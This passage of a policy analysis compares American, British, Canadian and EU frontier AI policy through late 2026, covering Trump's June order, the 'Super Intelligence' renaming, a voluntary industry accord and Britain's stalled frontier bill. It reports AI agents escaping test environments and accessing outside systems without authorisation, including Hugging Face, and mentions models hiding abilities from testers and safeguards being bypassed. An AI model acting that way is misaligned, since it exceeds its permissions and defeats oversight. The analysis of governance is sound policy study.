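Knowledge of a software flaw is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so a model that finds flaws quickly gives an advantage to whoever gets it first. With Mythos, a private company was choosing who that would be. The Action Plan had warned that frontier models could soon create new cyber risks. Mythos made this a practical problem that officials could address without adopting Biden's wider concerns.

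Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI in May but postponed the signing. Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May. The order he signed on 2 June was nearly identical to that draft, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

### How the June order works

Much of the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cyber defence. Trump gave officials 30 days to make it a priority for military, national security and civilian federal networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was to issue binding directives to other agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". The Treasury was to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate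 the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which repairs should go out first.

The part about the models themselves is short. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test and a voluntary scheme for early access. The process has four steps:

1. Officials measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models with a classified set of benchmarks. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government secrets, makes the designation after consulting other officials.
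2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

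Officials could have a model 30 days before the company releases it to partners, which may be well before the public release. Trump set no minimum interval between the partners' access and the public's. Anthropic had already released Mythos Preview in much the same way, to chosen organisations first. The order gives the government access before such partners and a say in who they are.

Biden's interim rules had identified powerful models by the amount of computation used in training. That measure is crude, but a company can calculate it and outsiders can estimate it. Trump's officials measure what a model can do, which follows the danger more closely because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in ability. But the threshold is secret, so the public cannot check whether officials have moved it, and even developers and researchers receive the assessments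 only "as appropriate".

Biden required companies to report their test results, whereas Trump invites them to hand over the model itself. This lets officials scrutinize the model much more closely, because they can run tests that the developer never thought of or preferred not to run. But the binding instructions in Trump's order apply only to the government. A company can refuse to hand over its model, and there is no penalty for refusing or for never asking whether a model qualifies.

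Trump also wrote that nothing in that section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House repeated the point in its fact sheet and contrasted his approach with Biden's "top-down" one. The clause stops officials from using the section to justify a licence, but it cannot stop Congress from creating one by law, and it does not mention compulsory reporting or testing.

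### The dangers in the June order

Trump named attacks on computer systems, theft of American technology by adversaries, and crimes committed with AI. He did not mention loss of control, or the biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that the Plan had covered less than a year earlier. Some of the tasks resemble those in Biden's order, but the range of dangers is much narrower.

The word "safety" is also missing. In the order, Trump promised the rapid deployment of "the best and most secure technology". The fact sheet changed this to "the best and safest tech", but security and safety are different. A model that is perfectly protected against theft can still behave in ways nobody wanted.

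The passage on crime has a similar limit. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to gain illegal access to a computer, including by "employing AI agents", systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This describes attacks with a human culprit and does not fit well when an agent breaks into a system without instructions. By September the companies had reported several such cases. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their models also went beyond the test environment.

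### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

The White House responded to these incidents in the last week of September, though its officials spent much of that week promoting AI. On 23 September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation. He also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses, according to the law firm Wiley's summary of the speech in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

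Six days later Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and "AI" with "SI", in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump wrote that today's systems do more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that the new name better reflects their "limitless opportunities" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

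The legal meaning stayed the same. Trump defined Super Intelligence as anything that meets the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, calls the immediate change "linguistic" and notes that Kratsios had 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term and any changes to existing laws. That put the deadline in late November.

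Researchers and AI companies usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Much of the concern about loss of control is about such systems. The federal definition of "Super Intelligence" also covers a program that recommends films. An official who wants to discuss the risks of machines far more capable than people now needs another term, and a reader of a federal report cannot tell from the term "SI risk" alone whether it refers to human extinction or to errors in a benefits calculator. There is no sign that Trump intended this effect, but it makes the documents less precise about the most serious risks.

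Politicians outside the administration have resisted the change. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in Congress, said Congress would use the new term only in its usual sense, for a frontier language model close to real superintelligence. Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". Federal agencies have mostly adopted the new one, but Giella found both on their websites. One State Department page, for example, describes a programme as a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then refers to "AI" four times.

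### The accord with six companies

On the day he signed the naming order, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a voluntary safety accord with six of them. The six were Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the leaders of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the meeting followed suggestions from technology leaders that they should slow frontier development or risk losing control of it.

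The accord contains no slowdown. The signatories agreed instead that each company training or deploying frontier models should have "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
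2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

This is the usual way for a large company to supervise its finances, applied to the behaviour of AI models. The layers guard against different failures. Engineers may overlook a fault in their own controls, an internal team may not want to embarrass its employer, and an outside auditor has no power over managers unless someone senior reads the report. But no layer includes a government agency, and the company chooses its own auditor. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and accepted that the measures might eventually be worth turning into laws or regulations.

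The accord uses "alignment" in the technical sense it had at Bletchley but not in the Action Plan. The word appears beside a promise about models that act "in unintended ways", which Mascellino links to the companies' disclosures about models that had reached outside systems.

The promise is narrower than the part of Biden's definition that covered evading human control. A model that hid its abilities from its testers but never accessed another computer would not break the accord's rule about hacking. Hiding them might count as a failure of alignment, but each company can interpret that word for itself.

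Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance also spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Vance had warned in Paris that large companies might ask for safety rules to burden smaller rivals. The accord avoids that problem because it binds only its participants, but it leaves the public relying on the large companies whose motives he had questioned.

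The people who signed or promoted the accord disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called it only "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought he considered the matter settled. Because the accord refers to future laws, both men can cite it in support of their positions.

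### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC will lead it. Trump said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its 120-day mandate runs until the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

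Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the Force as a body that will coordinate federal policy and deal with industry and public groups, with a mandate that covers safety, innovation and global leadership. The announcement does not specify which dangers safety includes.

The choice of leaders offers a few hints. An intelligence chief is well placed to deal with foreign theft and attack. The FTC had a part in the campaign against state laws, since Trump asked it in December to explain when federal consumer law overrides them. Neither leader comes from the Commerce Department, where the Action Plan had placed the centre that evaluates frontier models. The Justice Department also has a Super Intelligence Task Force, which has issued compliance guidance to companies. Giella treats it as the same body as Trump's, but the two may be separate.

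### Has catastrophic risk returned?

On one reading, catastrophic risk has returned to American policy under the name of security. The administration could hardly revive Biden's vocabulary after its vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety", but it now seeks early access to dangerous models, and the president has put his name to controls on biosecurity and alignment. The opposing reading is that only cyber risk has returned, because Mythos made it impossible to ignore, and that everything else still comes second to winning the AI race.

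| Danger or duty | Biden's order, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | June order, 2026 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Part of the definition of a dangerous model | Evaluations; screening of DNA orders | Absent | Biosecurity and chemical threats |
| Cyberattack | Part of the definition | Evaluations; defence of infrastructure | The only ground for designating a model | Named |
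| Evasion of human control | Part of the definition | No direct equivalent | Absent | "Alignment"; hacking "in unintended ways" |
| What companies must do | Report test results to the government | Nothing | Nothing; early access is voluntary | Keep a moral commitment to controls and audits |

The June order fits the cyber-only reading closely. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Nor would a model that was skilled at deceiving its developers but no better than others at breaking into computers.

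A cyberattack can itself be catastrophic if it shuts down power or hospitals across a region, but Trump did not describe harm on that scale. A better argument for the security reading is that officials with early access to a model might also test it for dangers beyond cybersecurity. The order neither requires nor rules out such tests, although the agreements with developers may limit how officials can use the model.

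The accord is harder to reconcile with the cyber-only reading, because it also covers biosecurity, chemical threats and a limited form of loss of control. But it is limited as evidence because the commitments are the companies'. Trump signed them but gave no agency a task, a budget or a power to carry them out. In his new instructions to officials in 2026, he told them to measure one frontier danger, hacking, and left the rest to the companies. The Action Plan's biosecurity proposals date from a year earlier, and when the White House listed its achievements in the June fact sheet, it cited the Plan for removing regulations and did not mention the evaluations.

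The race language has not weakened. In December 2025 Trump wrote that the United States must win the AI race, in June 2026 he promised to enhance its "global AI dominance", and in October he wanted it to keep leading the world. This language is consistent with both readings, because a government can pursue a race and still fear a catastrophe, and Biden also wanted American leadership. A better test is whether a danger can ever delay a model, and the 2026 documents do little to allow that. The closest thing to a delay is the period of government access before partners receive a model, and a company can decline to give that access. Neither the June order nor the accord gives officials the power to stop a release.

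The cyber-only reading is nearly right about what the government has taken on. The security reading is right that the wider dangers are back in a document the president signed, but so far only as something for companies to manage. The companies themselves use stronger language. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither "catastrophic" nor "existential" appears in the orders of December 2025 and June 2026. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

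### The position in December 2026

In early December the accord was still voluntary and the Super Intelligence Force was about halfway through its mandate. Trump himself now accepts that AI may pose some danger. Giella reports that on 4 December he praised the name "super intelligence" but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. In the same week Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the AI policy publication Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. None is law, but all three would let the government block dangerous models. Trump had asked for stronger state laws to be overridden, but none of the proposals would do this.

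## The United Kingdom from Bletchley to the AI Opportunities Action Plan and after

Unlike Trump's officials, British ministers never rejected AI safety. The institute that Rishi Sunak set up in 2023 to test frontier models has grown and has outlasted two changes of prime minister. But the plan that Keir Starmer adopted in January 2025 was mainly about economic growth, and Parliament has still not passed the frontier AI law that ministers promised alongside it. Since then the government has talked more and more about sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on.

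### Sunak's reasons for hosting a summit

The National AI Strategy of 2021 put its promise to prevent catastrophic risks near the end. In March 2023, Sunak's government gave these risks similarly low prominence in a white paper, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*. The government wanted existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It proposed no new law at first. The white paper mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of the unlikely but very harmful possibilities that a central team should monitor.

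Within three months Sunak had made it a personal cause. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June he announced the summit and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

Sunak gave his reasons most fully in a speech on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted a statement in which AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This went further than the governments did in the Bletchley Declaration. He also told his audience not to lose sleep over the extreme cases yet.

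Sunak based his case for a summit as much on governments' lack of a shared understanding of AI's risks as on the risks themselves, and he offered the summit as a way to build that understanding. He also argued that the companies building the models were the only ones testing them, which he compared to marking their own homework, and he offered a new AI Safety Institute as a remedy. He would not "rush to regulate", because he doubted that a state could write sensible laws about something it did not yet understand. In February 2024 his ministers accepted that AI would eventually need legislation but did not propose any.

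National advantage was probably a motive too. Britain could not match American or Chinese spending on AI, but it could test models built by others and bring governments together. So even before Labour came to power, AI safety was a way for Britain to gain an advantage as well as to reduce danger.

### Matt Clifford's fifty recommendations

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Within days the new government commissioned a plan from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. Clifford had helped prepare the Bletchley summit as Sunak's representative, so he knew the arguments about catastrophic risk well.

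His plan, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), came out on 13 January 2025. It is an independent report, written partly in the first person, and its 50 recommendations are not binding. The commitments are in a second document published the same day, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), in which ministers answered each recommendation and set dates. In the foreword, Starmer repeated the ambition of 2021, writing that the plan would "make our country an AI superpower", and said that "this race is speeding up".

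Clifford grouped the recommendations under three goals. Britain should invest in the foundations of AI (computing power, data, skills and regulation), spread its use through public services and the economy, and become "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

For the first goal, Clifford divided the computing power Britain needs into three parts. Sovereign compute is what the public sector owns or allocates, domestic compute is privately owned but in Britain, and international compute comes from agreements with friendly countries. He expected sovereign compute to be the smallest part, but wanted it for research, for start-ups, and for keeping critical services running if the market failed. He therefore recommended that the AI Research Resource, the state's pool of AI supercomputers, grow at least twentyfold by 2030.

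The twentyfold increase is much smaller than the growth in computing requirements that Clifford assumed in a footnote, which was fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years. He wrote that Britain would have to "run to stand still". Meeting the target would let researchers train several models a year, but it would not put the state in competition with the largest AI companies. It would also cost much less than twenty times as much, because he expected each pound spent on chips in 2030 to buy eight times as much computing.

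Private companies would build most of the data centres. To attract them, Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, areas with faster planning decisions and quicker access to clean power, perhaps in former industrial towns. Ministers agreed and chose Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters, as the first. They wanted a data centre there that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500.

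In his last and boldest recommendation, Clifford called for a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to maximise "the UK's stake in frontier AI". It would invest in companies, find them sites and data, and persuade founders to move to Britain. He modelled it on Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, which both actively steered industry. In return, the state would seek a share of the profits and influence over how frontier AI is governed. Ministers accepted the idea, though they called the unit a "function" for supporting national champions.

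Clifford justified this as an "asymmetric bet". If AI progress slows, Britain still gains from using today's systems and from its new infrastructure. If progress continues, a country with no stake in the industry will leave the important decisions to others. He did not discuss the case in which progress continues and the systems turn out to be dangerous to everybody, including their owners. A stake might give Britain a say over safety in that case, but owning shares in a frontier company also gives a government a financial reason not to slow that company down.

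### Where safety appears in the Plan

Safety comes up often in both documents of January 2025. It has three roles, and the quotations below are typical of each.

| Role of safety | Clifford's Plan | Ministers' response |
|---|---|---|
| A danger to reduce | Government must protect people from "the most significant risks presented by AI" | A law should protect against "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models |
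| A source of trust and adoption | Good regulation can "fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption" | The right rules "will drive AI trust and adoption across the economy" |
| A national asset | The AI Safety Institute is a "growing source of international influence for the UK" | Britain has "a world-leading infrastructure for AI safety" |

The second and third roles are much more common in Clifford's text than the first. He lists leadership on safety among the country's economic strengths, alongside its universities and start-ups. He cites the institute again as proof that the state can recruit the best researchers. The word "trustworthy" occurs once, where he says that adopting "high-performing, trustworthy AI at scale" will be critical to the government's aims.

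The table's first quotation is Clifford's plainest statement of danger, and in the next sentence he warned against "blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential". He did not say what the most significant risks are. Of the four kinds of risk that a plan might cover, he addressed only harm to rights, and only briefly, in remarks about privacy and marginalised groups. He did not mention AI-made weapons, cyberattacks using AI, loss of control or extinction. He predicted that systems able to "reason, plan and act" towards an objective would arrive "very soon", but he offered this as evidence of how fast the field was moving. The risks "from underinvesting and underpreparing" seemed to him much greater than those from doing too much.

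In Recommendation 23, Clifford said the institute should keep growing so that it could expand its research and remain a world leader. He also asked ministers to clarify quickly how they would regulate frontier models, and said a top priority of any such regulation should be to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" the institute had built up. The institute relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing before release, and a badly written law could have made them less open.

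In their response, ministers made the most important safety commitment of the day, which was not in Clifford's report. They promised to consult on legislation about the most powerful models and said they intended to make the institute a statutory body, giving it a basis in law that a later minister could not simply remove. They gave a date of spring 2025.

Safety still seemed to have become a lower priority. Only two of the 50 recommendations are mainly about AI safety, one on the institute and the other on methods for checking that AI systems work as claimed. Criticism grew in February 2025, when Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said the refusal could damage the country's credibility as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI. The government replied that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance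 and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. If that was the real reason, Britain's objection differed from that of Vance, who had come to Paris to complain about excessive regulation.

The better defence of the Plan is that a document about opportunities did not need to cover catastrophic risk, because the institute and the promised bill would. That was a fair answer in January 2025, but it became less convincing each time ministers put off the bill.

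In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, raised a separate complaint about Clifford in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). He had taken "a global lobbying role with Anthropic" and intended to remain chair of ARIA, which she considered "a clear conflict of interest". The announcement came more than a year after he wrote the Plan, so it is not evidence that Anthropic influenced the text. It does show that British governments draw their advice on AI from a small group.

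### What became of the frontier AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's programme for Parliament, Starmer promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. By June, the newspaper reported, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was planning a wider bill for the next session of Parliament that would also cover copyright.

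Widening the bill to include copyright made it harder to pass, because the copyright dispute could now hold up rules on dangerous models. Artists and publishers were already fighting the government over whether AI companies could train on their work without permission. Clifford had recommended looser copyright rules for AI training, and ministers had answered only that a consultation was under way.

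In *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, published on 29 January 2026, ministers reported that they had met 38 of the 50 commitments. They no longer mentioned the frontier bill or the promise to put the institute on a statutory footing. They wrote that they had "updated regulation", but their examples were mostly schemes in which companies can test products under supervision, along with extra money for regulators.

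The count of 38 is the government's own and measures promises kept more than results. For example, ministers had named five Growth Zones and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment, but they listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the work still to do. The compute programme had made more progress. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol had been running since July 2025, and the *UK Compute Roadmap* had set aside more than £1 billion for the twentyfold expansion.

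In the update, ministers called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth and public service transformation". Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, wrote that Britain would win only "if people have the confidence this technology is safe". This makes safety more necessary than it was in Clifford's version, where regulation could help growth but was not required for it. But a government can raise public confidence in AI without making AI safer. The institute's work was the part of the update closest to the concerns of Bletchley. The institute had tested 30 frontier models and started an international project on alignment, and it was gathering evidence on how the risks were changing. Ministers listed these as achievements but did not say what the tests had found.

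Kendall also called AI a source of "hard power". The phrase is part of the debate about sovereignty, which took up much of the next nine months.

### The £1.1 billion plan and the advice that followed it

Ministers had trouble saying what they meant by sovereignty. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (ai@cam, 2025), a Cambridge University policy brief published in November, described it as the ability to make strategic choices about how the country develops and uses AI, and judged that the government's approach could not yet deliver this. When Onwurah asked for the government's view the following spring, Narayan (2026), then a junior minister, answered that the topic was "complex and multifaceted".

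Kendall was more specific in a speech two weeks later, on 28 April. According to her department's summary, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), she described sovereignty as a matter of control and bargaining power, and cited the testing institute as an example of a government acting quickly. The institute had just evaluated Anthropic's Mythos and shown that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Kendall as saying that many countries wanted to learn from that work. Britain could now use its knowledge of dangerous models to its advantage, much as Clifford had hoped.

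On 8 June, Starmer's government promised £1.1 billion for chips and computing in the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The press release, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, allocates £750 million of this to a national AI supercomputer, including £400 million for its chips. Officials would commit £150 million of the chip money in advance to novel designs from start-ups and British firms. An early commitment from a buyer lets a young company raise money and develop a product it could not otherwise afford. Sovereignty here means having the machines, and some of the companies that design them, in Britain.

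In September, after Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer, *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, in the trade publication SC Media UK, described a £1.1 billion programme as a new policy. It was almost certainly the Hardware Plan, which had the same total and the same £750 million for the supercomputer and chips. "AI sovereignty plan" appears to be a journalist's name for it.

In July, a month or so after the Hardware Plan, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, sent a letter calling for a national AI sovereignty plan. It evidently did not think that hardware was enough. The government did not publish the letter until 19 October, which makes it look as though the council was responding to the September plan or had failed to notice it.

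The council had also seen the risk of depending on American models. In June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. According to the University of Surrey, the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until Washington lifted the controls on 1 July. The university's researchers advised governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A supercomputer in Britain would not have prevented the shutdown. SC Media UK quotes Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting as saying that a business that runs freely available models on British machines has "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty", because companies abroad still control the most capable models.

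The council's definition is broader than the Hardware Plan's. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* summarises it as enough influence over the development and use of AI to meet the country's goals, gain economic and public value, and stay resilient under pressure. This does not require Britain to make everything itself. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the council wanted ministers to decide "where national capability matters, where dependence is acceptable", and where Britain could lead.

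Its recommendations were accordingly more about choosing than about building:

- The government should map the country's AI infrastructure and put one official in charge of coordinating investment decisions.
- It should strengthen skills, research and access to data.
- It should try out British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, and reserve supercomputer time for the trials.
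- It should keep its access to the leading foreign systems, and consider an open-source British model that the Alan Turing Institute had proposed.

The council warned that without urgent action Britain would become "a high-value AI customer". One of Clifford's principles in the Plan had been to "invest in becoming a great customer", since government contracts can help young companies grow. The council feared that Britain would achieve this part of the Plan but fail to become a maker of AI.

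Neither kind of sovereignty does much to reduce catastrophic risk directly. A British model could help someone make a weapon as easily as an American one could, and the council's idea of resilience is more about losing access to a system than being harmed by it. But sovereignty can help indirectly, because a government that depends on a few foreign companies for its AI is badly placed to impose rules on them, and one with its own computers and experts can at least test what it buys.

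### Frontier risk after Mythos

Mythos brought frontier risk back into British policy, in warnings, reorganisation and spending, though not in law.

On 15 April 2026, Kendall and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, warned business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis 2026), that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses in computer systems, which had previously required rare expertise. Like Trump's order of June, the letter concerned cyberattack.

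Politicians soon raised other dangers. A member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and of Fable 5, another Anthropic model, before their launch. Some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, the member said, and Anthropic had released the model anyway. The member asked for a legal power to delay or stop such launches. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* records the minister's reply that the institute had tested both models and that the government had advised companies and regulators. If the member's account is right, early access let the government learn of a danger, but it could respond only with persuasion and advice.

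On 20 July, the day he became prime minister, Burnham broke up Kendall's department and promoted Kanishka Narayan to be Britain's first AI minister in the Cabinet. Four days later he appointed Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, to lead an AI Taskforce that would report directly to the prime minister and take responsibility for the institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). The change gave the institute's testers no new legal powers.

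Also in July, several OpenAI agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah recounted the incident in her September letter and asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. Her question concerned loss of control, the danger that Clifford had left out. Replying to a similar inquiry from the Commons business committee on 23 September, Narayan called the safety and security of the British people "our overriding priority", which is far stronger than anything in the Plan. But he promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", whereas twenty months earlier the government had a bill to consult on.

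Disagreement among ministers was part of the difficulty. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government that wanted to lead the world on regulation but struggled to settle how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The institute had its own reasons for caution. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but saw it "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. A body that depends on companies' goodwill cannot easily campaign for power over them, a problem Clifford had already raised in Recommendation 23.

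On 24 October the chancellor, John Healey, announced the AI part of his coming budget in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It included £165 million for defence against biological threats, of which £100 million would pay for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track them. Another £130 million was for cyber defence, including a centre that would use AI to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. The institute also received more money. A smaller sum, £60 million, was for extra direct investment in British AI companies.

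These are catastrophic risks, though not labelled as such, and the British response is wider than Trump's order of June 2026. But the Treasury wrote about threats from hostile people and from disease. It did not list loss of control among the dangers the security money is meant to address, unless that comes under the institute's general task of testing systems and understanding their risks. The Treasury also still made an economic argument, introducing the security measures by saying that the country would get the economic benefits of AI only if it was resilient to these threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so part of Britain's defence against AI-enabled biology will run on technology it does not control.

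In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the business committee used public trust as an argument for a law. They wrote that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it, which is close to what ministers had written in January. They also pointed out that AI agents had "broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards", and listed ten gaps in British policy. The institute has no statutory right of access to models. Companies have no general duty to report incidents or to supply safety evidence before a release, and the government has no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee also found a gap in the control of models that companies use internally before the public sees them. This part of the report deals with loss of control more directly than any British government plan since 2021.

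At the end of November the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. Downing Street published their letter the next day and, that evening, Burnham's letter on AI to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. The frontier AI law that Labour had promised in 2024 still did not exist.

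## Canada and the European Union: sovereignty plans beside safety rules

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a package of measures on technological sovereignty. The next day the Canadian government launched a national AI strategy with sovereignty among its three priorities. Both wanted to depend less on foreign technology and kept the language of trust that the White House had mostly dropped. Their laws are very different. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control, although the EU's AI plans hardly mention these risks. Canada's AI bill died in Parliament in 2025, and the new strategy does not propose a replacement.

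### Canada: from research talent to "AI for All"

The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2017, often considered the world's first national AI strategy, was mainly a research programme. The federal government gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to attract and keep AI scientists and to support institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. CIFAR was also to develop expertise on the economic, ethical and legal implications of AI. Officials already worried about American technology companies, mostly because those companies were hiring Canadian professors.

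By 2026 the government feared losing companies and control over data and computing, as well as professors. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, known as "AI for All", from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, kept the three institutes and promised more research posts. It also raised concerns that Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms, that companies store sensitive data abroad, and that nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters in another country. Canadians had helped to invent modern AI, but only 12% of the country's businesses used it, and an international study ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems.

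The three priorities of trust, opportunity and sovereignty follow from this diagnosis. Officials reasoned that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. Training, jobs and support for small firms would then spread the benefits, and Canadian control of the infrastructure would keep more of those benefits in the country. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034.

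Canadian officials called trust the "north star" of AI for All and used the word in much the same sense as the strategies of 2019 did, discussing biased algorithms, privacy, deepfakes and automated decisions about hiring and lending. In Trump's Action Plan, by contrast, "trustworthy" had come to mean politically neutral. Yet the Canadians valued trust largely as a means to adoption, as British ministers did in January 2026. They wrote that "trust is not a brake on innovation" and that a country that protects its people can move "faster, not slower". That is probably true of privacy law, but less obviously true of a rule that delays a powerful model to prevent an unlikely disaster.

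Prime Minister Mark Carney warned at the launch that critical parts of Canada's AI ecosystem could remain "under foreign control" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, by the law firm Blakes, lists this lack of control among the key risks the government set out to address, alongside trust and safety.

The government's remedy is "build-partner-buy". Canada would build the most important capabilities itself where possible, and otherwise share them with allies or buy them. It would build a public supercomputer, take stakes in promising AI companies and act as an early customer for them. It would also expand the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which it formed with Germany in February 2026 to share models, infrastructure and standards for evaluating AI.

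The plan leaves a lot of room for foreign companies. Officials cited an estimate that Canadian businesses will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, and expected hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to supply much of it. The partnerships they were finalising for Canadian-controlled data centres had proposed 850 megawatts by then. If both figures hold, sovereign computing would meet about 15% of the need.

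### Frontier risk in the Canadian strategy

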